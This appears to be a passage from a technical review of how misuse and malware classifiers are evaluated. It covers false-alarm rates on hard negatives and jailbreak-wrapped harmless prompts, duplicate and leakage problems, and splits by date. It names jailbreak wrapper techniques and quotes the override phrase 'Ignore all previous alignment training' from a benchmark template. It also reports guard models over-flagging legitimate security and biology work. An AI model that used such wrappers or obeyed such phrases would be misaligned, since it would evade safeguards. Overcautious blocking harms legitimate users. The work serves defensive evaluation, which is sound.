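| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
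| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |

Flash Lite and the rolling-window probe have the same false positive rate on ordinary prompts. On short hard negatives, Flash Lite's rate is almost four times the probe's, even though it also misses more attacks. A test on ordinary prompts alone would not have shown this difference.

The hard-negative sets seem to be small, since most of the percentages are consistent with about 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. At those sizes, the 95% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash are roughly 9% to 21% on the prompts and 12% to 31% on the conversations. Chance could explain the difference between its two hard-negative rates, but not how far both are above 0.3%.

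Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on hard negatives acceptable. Their weighted error counts the false positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives, and they set the probes' thresholds on a validation set with no hard negatives. This is reasonable for a company whose users seldom ask about security, but it puts most of the burden on a small group. At the measured rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about one in 330 prompts from an ordinary programmer and one in seven from a security analyst whose prompts are all hard negatives. Biologists probably had a similar experience with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, judging by how many diverted requests Anthropic could release by narrowing its rules.

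### Harmful words in harmless requests

Many researchers test for excessive caution with XSTest, a 2024 set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Its guard model, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the paper concludes that the model has no tendency to over-refuse.

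XSTest mainly shows whether a classifier takes words in context. For example, anyone who reads the whole sentence can see that killing a process is not violence. XSTest does not test dual-use requests, so a classifier can do well on it and still flag much of a security team's work.

XSTest catches problems that ordinary test questions miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared defences for language models, including Self-Reminder and RPO, which add protective text to the prompt. With either in place, the model refused on average less than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, the model refused 12.22% of prompts with no defence; Self-Reminder raised that rate by 8.34 percentage points and RPO by 16.11. Neither is a classifier, but a developer who tested a classifier only on school maths could miss the same kind of problem.

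False positive rates can vary widely even among ordinary prompts. When built on a small Llama model, the classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged an average of 1.2% of prompts across seven harmless benchmarks. It flagged none of the prompts in GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, but 5.3% of those in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. A chatbot company should pay more attention to the Alpaca figure. Adding another maths benchmark would have lowered the average without making the classifier any better for the company's users.

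*Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses an even narrower test. All 2,000 harmless prompts in its test set and all 13,000 in its training set come from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. The test can't measure how the classifier treats hard negatives, and the result may partly reflect training on prompts from the same source.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak form

On the 300 plainly harmless prompts in BELLS-O, 19 of the 24 supervisors had false positive rates below 1%. Lakera Guard was the main outlier at 20.3%. The differences among the others are too small to rank them, since even a supervisor that flagged none of the 300 prompts could have a true rate of up to 1.3%.

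When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak form, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for five specialised detectors and 14.2% for 14 general language models. PIGuard flagged 58.5% of these prompts but only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in two prompt-injection datasets.

These rates are averages over three sets of jailbreak-shaped prompts, and they differ widely between sets. GPT-5.4 flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues made with their own 13 techniques, but 31.0% of those in WildJailbreak, a public collection. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, flagged 40.7% of the first set and 11.9% of the second. Either model could therefore look far better than the other, depending on the set. The third set is a weak basis for general conclusions because all 836 of its harmless prompts contain the same sentence in different wrappings.

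The flag rate also depends on how blocked requests are scored. Waibl and colleagues counted a request as flagged if the model's provider blocked it before the model gave a verdict. Without the blocks by Anthropic's classifiers, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 14.4% to 3.5%.

One could dispute that these are false alarms, because Waibl and colleagues label prompts by intent. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same choice for role-play and hypothetical scenarios that contain harmless requests. One model in its experiments refused 17.5% of such prompts, and the researchers trained it to answer them. People write role-play and hypothetical questions for innocent reasons, so this choice seems right for many wrappers.

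The harmless label is less convincing for other prompts. One template in the BELLS-O set includes instructions to "Ignore all previous alignment training" and carry out the request without refusal. An answer about gardening would harm nobody, but people with ordinary gardening questions rarely write like that, and someone testing a new jailbreak might well start with a harmless question. If reusable jailbreak texts count as jailbreaks even without a harmful request, as they do in Piet and colleagues' work, many of the false positives are correct detections.

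The dispute affects the two types of supervisor differently. In Waibl and colleagues' set, the median general model flagged 43.5% of harmless requests inside structured text such as the template above, and 16.8% of those using psychological tricks. It flagged no more than about 2% with any other technique, so most of its false alarms fall where the label is most debatable. The median specialised detector also flagged 43% of harmless requests written in simple codes and 51% of those with sensitive words broken up by stray characters. These prompts contain no instruction to ignore safety rules, though they may look odd.

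A builder can avoid having to settle the argument by comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests flagged, then the share of harmless requests flagged.

| Wrapper | Lakera Guard | PIGuard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple codes | 75.0% / 58.0% | 79.5% / 79.0% | 93.9% / 0.0% |
| Structured text | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96.5% / 48.0% |
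| ASCII art | 43.1% / 44.0% | 90.0% / 88.0% | 11.6% / 0.0% |
| Psychological tricks | 99.2% / 94.0% | 91.3% / 94.0% | 95.0% / 19.0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 92.4% / 8.0% | 48.5% / 44.0% | 94.5% / 0.0% |

With 100 harmless prompts per wrapper, the second figure in each cell is uncertain by up to about 10 points. PIGuard flagged harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate in all five rows, so its verdict depended almost entirely on the wrapper. Lakera Guard clearly separated harmful from harmless requests only when the wrapper was a nonsense suffix. Under either labelling rule, a company would learn little from the two classifiers' verdicts about whether a user is asking for something harmful.

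### Reporting each kind separately

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) separately reports the share of disguised harmless prompts that its monitors flag and the share of disguised harmful prompts that they pass. A builder could extend this by reporting the flagged share for each of five harmless sets.

| Harmless set | Where to get it | How to break down the result |
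|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Random sample of the product's traffic, checked for misuse | By task, such as coding or general chat |
| Misleading words | XSTest or a similar collection | One rate is enough |
| Hard negatives | Experts in each harm that the classifier covers | By harm, with conversations separate |
| Jailbreak form | Harmless requests in the same wrappers as the harmful ones | By wrapper, beside recall |
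| Safe answers to harmful questions | Refusals and harmless general information | By type of answer |

The ordinary set has to be the largest. To show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a builder needs about 3,800 ordinary prompts with no false alarms. Hard negatives have higher false-alarm rates, so the builder needs fewer of them. With 400 hard negatives, a measured rate of 14% is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and the set is small enough that experts can realistically check it.

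The last set, refusals and safe answers to harmful questions, applies only to classifiers that read responses, and builders can easily overlook it. In the BELLS-O output test, every harmless answer follows a harmless question and every harmful answer follows a harmful one, so a filter that looked only at the question could get every pair right. Adding this set would expose such a filter, because it would mark the refusals and safe answers as harmful.

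The developer should apply one threshold to all five sets. If security professionals are an important group of users, the developer should also include some hard negatives in the validation set, so that those users' requests influence the choice of threshold. Malware researchers could make a similar split by keeping the hacking and scanning tools that Dambra and colleagues removed, checking by hand that they are legitimate, and reporting false alarms on them separately from those on other software.

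## Removing duplicates and keeping test data out of training

The rates discussed so far are reliable only if the examples in an evaluation set are new to the classifier and differ from one another. Many collections meet neither condition. Malware authors repackage the same program hundreds of times, people copy a jailbreak from a forum and change a few words, and dataset builders insert dozens of requests into one template.

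Exact duplicates are identical files or texts. Near-duplicates differ only in details unrelated to harm, such as an app's icon or a prompt's punctuation. If the training set contains a copy of a test example, the classifier can label that example correctly because it has memorised the copy. Prompts made from one template contain different requests, but a classifier that has memorised the template's opening sentence can label all of them correctly without using the request.

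Suppose an evaluation set has 100 harmful prompts. Forty are lightly edited copies of a jailbreak in the training set, and the other 60 are new and all different. The classifier catches all 40 copies and 36 of the new prompts. Measured recall is 76%, but recall on the new prompts is only 60%.

Copies in the test set distort recall even if none of them are in the training set. Suppose a test set has 100 misuse prompts, 40 of which are copies of one prompt, and the classifier catches 36 of the other 60. It will probably catch all 40 copies or miss all 40, so recall will be either 76% or 36%, depending on that one prompt. With only one copy in the set, recall would be 61% or 59%.

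Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, found that 348 of the 385 malware samples in one month of an Android dataset had identical features. They trained the same neural network five times, changing only its random starting weights. For that month, two of the networks had an F1 of about 94%, and the other three scored between 21% and 25%.

### Repeated apps in DREBIN

The DREBIN dataset contains 5,560 malicious Android apps collected between 2010 and 2012, and comes from the same project as the DREBIN features. It is still popular. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 papers that propose Android malware detectors and found that 37% used the dataset.

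Irolla and Dey (2018) reported in *The duplication issue within the Drebin dataset* that 49.35% of the apps had at least one duplicate with exactly the same sequence of instructions. The duplicates differed only in embedded resources and some strings. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) also put the share of exact copies at almost 50%.

How much duplication a researcher finds depends on what they compare. In *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) removed duplicates from DREBIN at several levels.

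| What has to match | Apps left, of 5,560 |
|---|---|
| The file that contains the app's code | 3,559 |
| The sequence of instructions | 2,859 |
| The sequence of calls to Android's own functions | 2,646 |

Comparing hashes of whole app files would have removed no duplicates, because changing a single image changes the file's hash. Comparing only the code files can also miss nearly all duplicates. In the Mecor malware family, 0.27% of the samples shared a code file with another sample, but 97.58% shared a sequence of instructions.

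### One point or seventeen

Researchers disagree about how much repeats affect scores. Zhao and colleagues trained detectors on sets of equal size with and without repeats, using cross-validation. On DREBIN, F1 for malware was 96.81% with repeated code files and 95.72% without them. Across three datasets, no measure differed by more than about 1.3 points, and they concluded that the effect on this kind of detector was marginal. (It was larger for programs that sort malware into families without using labels.)

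This result probably understates the problem. Different code can produce the same features, so between 12% and 27% of the feature lists in the "deduplicated" DREBIN sets were still repeats, compared with 44% to 57% in the other sets. The scores were also too high to rise much, and an increase from 95.72% to 96.81% closes about a quarter of the gap to 100%.

Removing duplicates also has two effects that can cancel out, as Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*. Two apps counted as duplicates if both called the same Android functions equally often. Removing duplicates left 2,588 of 4,800 malware samples and 4,291 of 4,800 goodware samples. The researchers removed them first from the training data alone, then from the test data too. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the verdicts and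 the labels for four of their eight detectors.

| Detector | Repeats in both | Removed from training | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.868 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICCDetector | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.726 |
| BasicBlocks | 0.726 | 0.849 | 0.814 |

Six of the eight detectors improved when duplicates were removed from the training data, probably because large groups of copies no longer crowded out rarer malware. Six scored lower once duplicates were removed from the test data. Comparing only the first and last columns would suggest that duplicates had hidden how well BasicBlocks works and exaggerated how well Drebin does.

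Alam and colleagues found much larger effects. One of their datasets uses the DREBIN features but contains apps from 2019 to 2021, and about half of its training examples were duplicates. Removing duplicates from all the data lowered one neural network's F1 from 74.7% to 57.4%. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 63.7% to 59.5%, so the network went from leading it by 11 points to trailing it by about two. On APIGraph, five of the six detectors lost between three and seven points, and the sixth, the same network, lost nothing.

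Differences in testing could explain why these drops are larger than those Zhao and colleagues measured. Alam and colleagues tested on later months and averaged the results, so a month dominated by one sample counted as much as any other. Their detectors also started far below 95%. A published score doesn't show whether repeats changed it by one point or by seventeen, so the builder has to remove them and measure again.

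### Grouping before splitting

A builder can handle copies and templates with one procedure, before dividing the data into training, validation and evaluation sets.

1. Hash every example. A hash function turns a file or text into a short code, and identical inputs always give the same code. For prompts, ignore capitals, spacing and punctuation when hashing, but keep the original text, because some jailbreaks depend on odd spacing.
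2. Search for similar examples. One method lists every run of, say, five words in each prompt. If *A* and *B* are the lists for two prompts, their similarity is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, can also find paraphrases.
3. Put linked examples into one group. Include links that the search may miss, such as prompts from the same template, translations of one request, several answers to one prompt and parts of one conversation.
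4. Assign each group as a whole to training, validation or evaluation.
5. Within the evaluation set, keep one example from each group or give every group the same weight.

The builder also has to choose how similar two examples must be to count as linked, and should read some pairs on either side of the cutoff. Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose a strict rule for Android apps in *Better Call Graphs*. They removed an app only if six properties of its map of function calls exactly matched another app's, and accepted that they would miss copies that differed by a function or two. A strict rule makes sense for deleting examples, but a looser one is safer for grouping them, because putting two unrelated prompts on the same side of the split does almost no harm, while separating two copies raises the score.

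Deleting near-duplicates can remove the most useful harmless examples. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" are nearly the same text, so an automatic filter might keep only one of them. The builder should delete near-duplicates only when they have the same label, and should keep those with different labels together in either the training set or the test set.

A single identifier is rarely enough to form the groups. Tegegn and Rubin used file hashes and also removed repeats by app name, keeping the latest version of each app. Matching by name would miss three DREBIN apps that Zhao and colleagues list, which have different names but the same instructions. Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that used only the names of the code packages inside each app, and it did about as well as leading detectors, sometimes better. Apps can evidently still have a lot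 in common after the obvious copies are removed, so grouping them by developer or shared code would make a stricter test.

Jailbreak sets are harder to split because each prompt combines a request with a wrapper. Suppose a builder puts 100 requests into each of ten wrappers. Grouping prompts that share either one would put all 1,000 in a single group. Instead, the builder could train on 80 requests in seven wrappers and test on the other 20 requests in the other three. This gives 560 prompts for training and 60 for testing. The remaining 380 are left out of both sets because they combine a training request with a test wrapper, or a test request with a training wrapper. Testing each of these two kinds separately would show whether the classifier has more trouble with new requests or new wrappers.

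The search for duplicates should cover every dataset, because datasets contain samples copied from one another. Zhao and colleagues found 97.54% of the apps in Genome, an older malware dataset, in DREBIN as well. A researcher who trained on DREBIN and tested on Genome would be testing almost entirely on training data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation has the same weakness if any of the training datasets contains copies of the held-out prompts.

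Some tests should include repeats. If thousands of people send the same jailbreak, a classifier that recognises it is useful. When Alam and colleagues tested detectors that they retrained every month, they removed repeats within a month but kept samples that came back in later months, because such a detector must keep recognising them. A builder can report one recall figure for unique, unseen prompts and another weighted by how often each prompt occurs in traffic.

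### Other ways for test data to get into training

Splitting by group does not stop researchers from using the evaluation set too early. Arp and colleagues divide data snooping into test, temporal and selective snooping.

Test snooping means using the evaluation set before the final test, for instance to choose features or settings. It can happen by accident. Researchers often compute word weights over a whole collection before splitting it, so the test examples influence the features. A developer who keeps rewriting a guard model's instructions until its benchmark score improves is also using the test to build the classifier, even without training on any test prompts.

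Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that would not be available in practice. Arp and colleagues give the example of removing outliers using statistics from the training and test data combined. For a misuse classifier, this could mean deleting garbled prompts from the evaluation set because they look unusual, even though users will send garbled prompts too.

Temporal snooping means ignoring the order in which examples appeared, so that a detector trains on examples newer than some of those it is tested on. Preventing it requires splitting the data into training and test sets by date.

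Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data during collection and storing it apart until the final evaluation. This works less well for a public dataset, because researchers gradually learn its peculiarities and design their methods around them, even if they all keep the test data out of training. Arp and colleagues therefore advise also testing on more recent data.

### When the language model has seen the test

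Builders who start from an existing language model can keep test examples out of their own training data, but not out of the data the model was already trained on. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leaked test data by adding test examples to the data they used to fine-tune models. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount added.

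A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. If a classifier's honest score is *s*, and it gets every leaked example right while doing no better on the rest, then leaking a share *ℓ* of the test raises the score by

gain = *ℓ* × (1 − *s*).

A gain of 0.08 to 0.11 from a 20% leak corresponds to a score between 0.45 and 0.60 without the leak. This arithmetic is exact for recall but only approximate for F1. The same leak could add at most one percentage point to a recall of 95%. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak classifiers most, making them look closer to strong ones.

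This experiment is a severe case because the models were fine-tuned on the leaked examples while learning the task itself. A model trained on web text that contained a benchmark prompt may never have been trained on the prompt's label, and would probably gain less.

### From 91% on public prompts to 34% on new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, but says the results cannot prove it.

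Part of the gap between the two sets has nothing to do with memory. According to Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will be much higher on the public set. Recall avoids this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals narrow it down to these ranges:

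| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so most of its "generalization gap" comes from the different share of harmless prompts. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and far too large to be chance, even with the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set.

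The new prompts also differed in style from the public ones. Young wrote them to sound like ordinary business or research, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Nothing in the wording is harmful, and a guard model could reasonably let it through. Young describes the prompts in JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, as direct requests with explicit harmful keywords, which a classifier can recognise from vocabulary alone.

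If Qwen3Guard's recall on the public prompts would also be about a third without memorisation, the formula for leaks implies that it would need to have memorised roughly 86% of the harmful ones to reach 90%. That is possible, since all of them were published. But Qwen3Guard also caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, of which at most 40% came from existing datasets. Even if it had memorised all of those, it must have caught at least 91% of the handwritten and synthetic prompts.

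The BELLS-O result shows that Qwen3Guard can detect plainly harmful requests it has not seen before. It does not show that the model can handle Young's business prompts, because the result comes from a strict mode and a set with no borderline requests. Leakage may have raised the 91% somewhat, but most of the fall probably comes from the different kind of prompt, and perhaps from debatable labels.

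A similar change of task complicates the results for GuardNet, a small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version had an F1 of 0.87 on the team's own 50 prompts and 0.667 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper acknowledges a partial leak in the 50-prompt test, because the language model that wrote the prompts may have reproduced known attacks. But the harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of direct requests, not injections or jailbreaks. A detector that flagged all 200 prompts would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and the same F1 of 0.667. The lower score therefore suggests that this version could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is weak evidence of how much the leak raised the score on the 50 prompts.

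To measure leakage, a builder needs unpublished prompts that otherwise match the published ones. The people writing them should follow the original instructions and cover the same harms with similar length and directness. Annotators who don't know which prompts are new can then check that the two sets are equally clear and difficult. If a classifier still does much better on the published set, memorization is the most likely explanation.

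## Splitting by date and testing over time

An evaluation set with no duplicates can still be too easy if some of the training examples are newer than the test examples. Suppose a family of Android malware first appears in June 2016 and researchers collect 200 different samples of it. They mix these with their other apps from 2014 to 2016 and run ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data each time. In each round, the detector trains on about 180 samples of the new family before it is tested on the rest, whereas a detector that a company trained at the end of 2015 would have had no samples of that family to train on.

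A random split therefore estimates how well a detector would work if malware stopped changing, but a company that installs the detector needs to know how well it will work on next month's malware.

### Two rules about dates

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out two rules for dates, along with a third about the proportion of malware. The first, which earlier researchers had also proposed, is that all training data must be older than all test data:

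time(*a*) < time(*b*) for every training example *a* and every test example *b*.

The second rule is that the harmful and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same stretch of time. If all the malware is from 2014 and all the goodware from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for functions that Android did not have in 2014. The year is then a shortcut, as the app store was in the experiments described earlier.

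Prompts also contain clues to when they were written. Piet and colleagues quote a jailbreak popular in June 2023 that tells the model its "knowledge is cut off in 2021". If a builder combined jailbreaks like this with harmless prompts from 2026, a classifier could score well by recognising the year.

To measure how much the rules matter, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained three detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. DREBIN is a linear detector, MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call each other, and the third, which later papers call DeepDrebin, is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN.

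### One score for many months

Testing month by month produces a curve, and Pendlebury and colleagues introduced AUT, the area under that curve, to summarise it. If *f*(*k*) is the score in test month *k*, such as F1, and there are *N* months, then

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, and the mean of these, 0.67, is the AUT. It differs slightly from the plain mean of the four scores, 0.65, because it gives the first and last months half as much weight as the others.

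A detector with the same four scores in reverse order would also have an AUT of 0.67, although one detector is getting worse and the other better. Evaluations should therefore report the monthly curve alongside AUT.

AUT also gives a month with few examples as much weight as any other. The Transcendent dataset has only 75 apps for December 2016. Chow and colleagues report that leaving out that month raised the HCC detector's yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. As a rule of thumb, Pendlebury and colleagues make each period long enough to contain at least 1,000 apps. For a misuse classifier, the number of harmful examples matters more than the total. With 50 harmful prompts in a month, a measured recall of 90% is uncertain by about eight points either way.

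### From 0.99 to 0.32

The table compares the published F1 scores with those on the new dataset, first with random splits and then under the rules.

| Detector | Best published F1 | Ten-fold cross-validation | AUT over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | about 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Neural network | slightly below its ten-fold score | close to DREBIN's | 0.64 |

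MaMaDroid had the highest published score but did worst when the detectors were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Its published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, which explains most of the drop to 0.83. The neural network did best over the two years, though DREBIN was ahead for the first few months.

Breaking just one of the rules raised the scores. When the malware and goodware came from different periods, DREBIN's F1 was 0.77 and MaMaDroid's was 0.65. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the detectors on apps older than their training data, the F1 scores were 0.76 and 0.49.

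Under the rules, the detectors' main problem was missed malware. Averaged over time in the same way as F1, DREBIN's precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.48. MaMaDroid's precision was about the same, but its recall was only 0.20. A company that watched only for complaints about false alarms might not have noticed how much malware its detector was missing.

An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested DREBIN and the neural network over four years. It used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, apparently the same collection as in Transcendent. DREBIN and the network had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation, but their AUTs over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. The network was still slightly ahead after two years, 0.64 to 0.61, so its lead in the first study depended on when the test ended.

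The longer study also complicates the second rule, because mismatched periods lowered DREBIN's score from 0.47 to 0.30, whereas they had raised it in the first study. A detector that learns to tell years apart will do badly if years and labels don't line up in the test set as they did in training. A builder therefore can't correct for mismatched dates by assuming that they always raise the classifier's score.

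These results are for Android. Kan and colleagues also examined Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift there.

Few companies would leave a detector unchanged for four years, so a builder should also test it with the updates it will get in use. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on all the earlier test apps with their correct labels, which raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.82 but required labels for almost 72,000 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps about which the detector was least certain, 709 in all, raised AUT to 0.71, more than half of the gain from labelling every app.

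### An app has several dates

Sorting Android apps by date is complicated because each app has at least three kinds of date. Its creation date is usually when the file containing its code was last changed. Its publication date is the day it appeared in a store. Third parties add other dates, such as the day AndroZoo downloaded the app or the day somebody first submitted it to VirusTotal.

The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets both follow the *TESSERACT* rules, but scores on them differ. Chow and colleagues suspected that the choice of date contributes to this difference, because APIGraph uses the date of first submission to VirusTotal while Transcendent uses the creation date. The datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the dates contribute.

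An app's publication date often differs from the date it entered VirusTotal or AndroZoo. Chow and colleagues studied 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. For each month, they used cosine similarity to compare the apps published that month with those that entered VirusTotal or AndroZoo that month. If the two lists are equally long, the similarity is the share of apps they have in common. For malware in 2021, the similarity was 0.23 for VirusTotal and 0.71 for AndroZoo.

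VirusTotal's dates for malware in 2023 matched the publication dates no better than random later dates did, even after Chow and colleagues stretched and shifted the timelines to fit each other as well as possible. A researcher therefore couldn't correct the dates by subtracting a steady delay.

Attackers can also change creation dates, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove them by default. Pendlebury and colleagues checked the creation dates of 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's records and found that they always matched, but those apps were from 2014 to 2016. Old malware is also uploaded again, so an app written in 2014 and re-uploaded in 2018 belongs in the training data by creation date but in the test data by publication date.

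The right date depends on the purpose of the test. Creation dates, where they are reliable, show how malware develops. Publication dates show what a detector in an app store would have faced in a given month, and Chow and colleagues insist on them for any dataset meant to represent a store. Of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed, 33 were built without regard to the type of date.

### One split can be lucky

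Even when every sample is dated correctly, a test's results depend on which years the researchers chose. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year of the Transcendent dataset from 2014 to 2017 and tested each one on the following year. The first row of the table adds yearly results from Kan and colleagues, who trained DREBIN on 2014 data and never updated it. All figures are AUT for F1.

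| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, trained once | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| DREBIN, trained on the year before | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin, trained on the year before | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan, trained on the year before | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

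A researcher who tested DREBIN on a single year would report 0.80 for 2018 but 0.63 for 2017. The choice of year can also change which detector scores best. MalScan, which analyses the map of an app's function calls, was the best of the three in 2018 and far behind in every other year. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend rolling windows, where researchers train on one period, test on the next, move both forward and repeat, then report the mean and standard deviation. Only seven of the 42 datasets in their survey had been tested on several splits.

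Comparing the first two rows shows whether the score fell because apps became harder to classify or because the detector's training data was out of date. The rows agree for 2015, when both versions had trained on apps from 2014, so the two studies seem comparable. By 2018 the old version scored 0.39 and the freshly trained one 0.80. The 2018 apps were evidently harder for a detector last trained on 2014 apps, but not harder to classify in general.

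Four yearly results are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and their mean is weak evidence about years outside the dataset. Chow and colleagues also built new datasets of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, following their own advice on dates, stores, thresholds and size. HCC had a mean AUT of 0.46 on these, compared with 0.72 on Transcendent. Because so many choices changed at once, we can't attribute the drop to the dates alone.

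### Ten months of jailbreaks

The closest equivalent for AI misuse is JailbreaksOverTime, a benchmark built by Piet and colleagues. It combines about 3,900 jailbreaks with the 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts described earlier. Piet and colleagues report that the dates run from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are the relabelled JailbreakHub posts, which have real dates.

The other 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 usable jailbreaks, and simulated daily use as follows:

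1. Find the day on which each jailbreak had the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treat it as the day the jailbreak appeared.
2. Estimate the votes for days without an archived copy by drawing a straight line between the copies before and after.
3. Draw ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws, on average, imitate novices, who favour jailbreaks with many votes. The rest imitate experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest.
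4. Add a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacks one.

They then trained a detector, a version of the language model Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

For a second version, Piet and colleagues retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, treating those labels as correct. They also tried weekly retraining with the true labels, which would be too expensive in practice. The table gives miss rates at two false positive rates, and miss rates are comparable only when the false positive rate is the same.

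| Detector and test period | Misses at 1% false positives | Misses at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained, all nine months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Never retrained, last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, all nine months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels, all nine months | 0.2% | 0.3% |

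At the stricter setting, retraining the detector on its own labels cut its misses from about 4% to 0.3%, as much as retraining on true labels did. The evidence is weaker at a 1% false positive rate. Piet and colleagues repeated the main experiment ten times, and the unchanged detector's recall was uncertain by two points. At that rate, the range of uncertainty includes the recall of the retrained versions.

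The method also needs enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, the self-taught detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% for an unchanged detector and 0.2% for one retrained on true labels. Retraining it monthly instead of weekly removed nearly all of the benefit. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-taught detector did slightly worse than the unchanged one, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks instead of 2.0%.

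The self-taught detector handled sudden changes poorly. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically and had no examples in the benchmark. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. Their other detector, which checks whether a suspected jailbreak works with known harmful questions, caught 40% and 59%. A detector's record against gradual change is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a new kind of attack, and an even worse guide to how it will handle someone deliberately trying to evade it.

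### How far to trust the 5.5%

The jailbreak detector's performance also declined over time, as in the malware studies, but by far less. DREBIN missed about half the malware over two years, while the jailbreak detector missed about one jailbreak in 18 at its worst. Several features of the benchmark could make the decline smaller or larger than it would be in real traffic.

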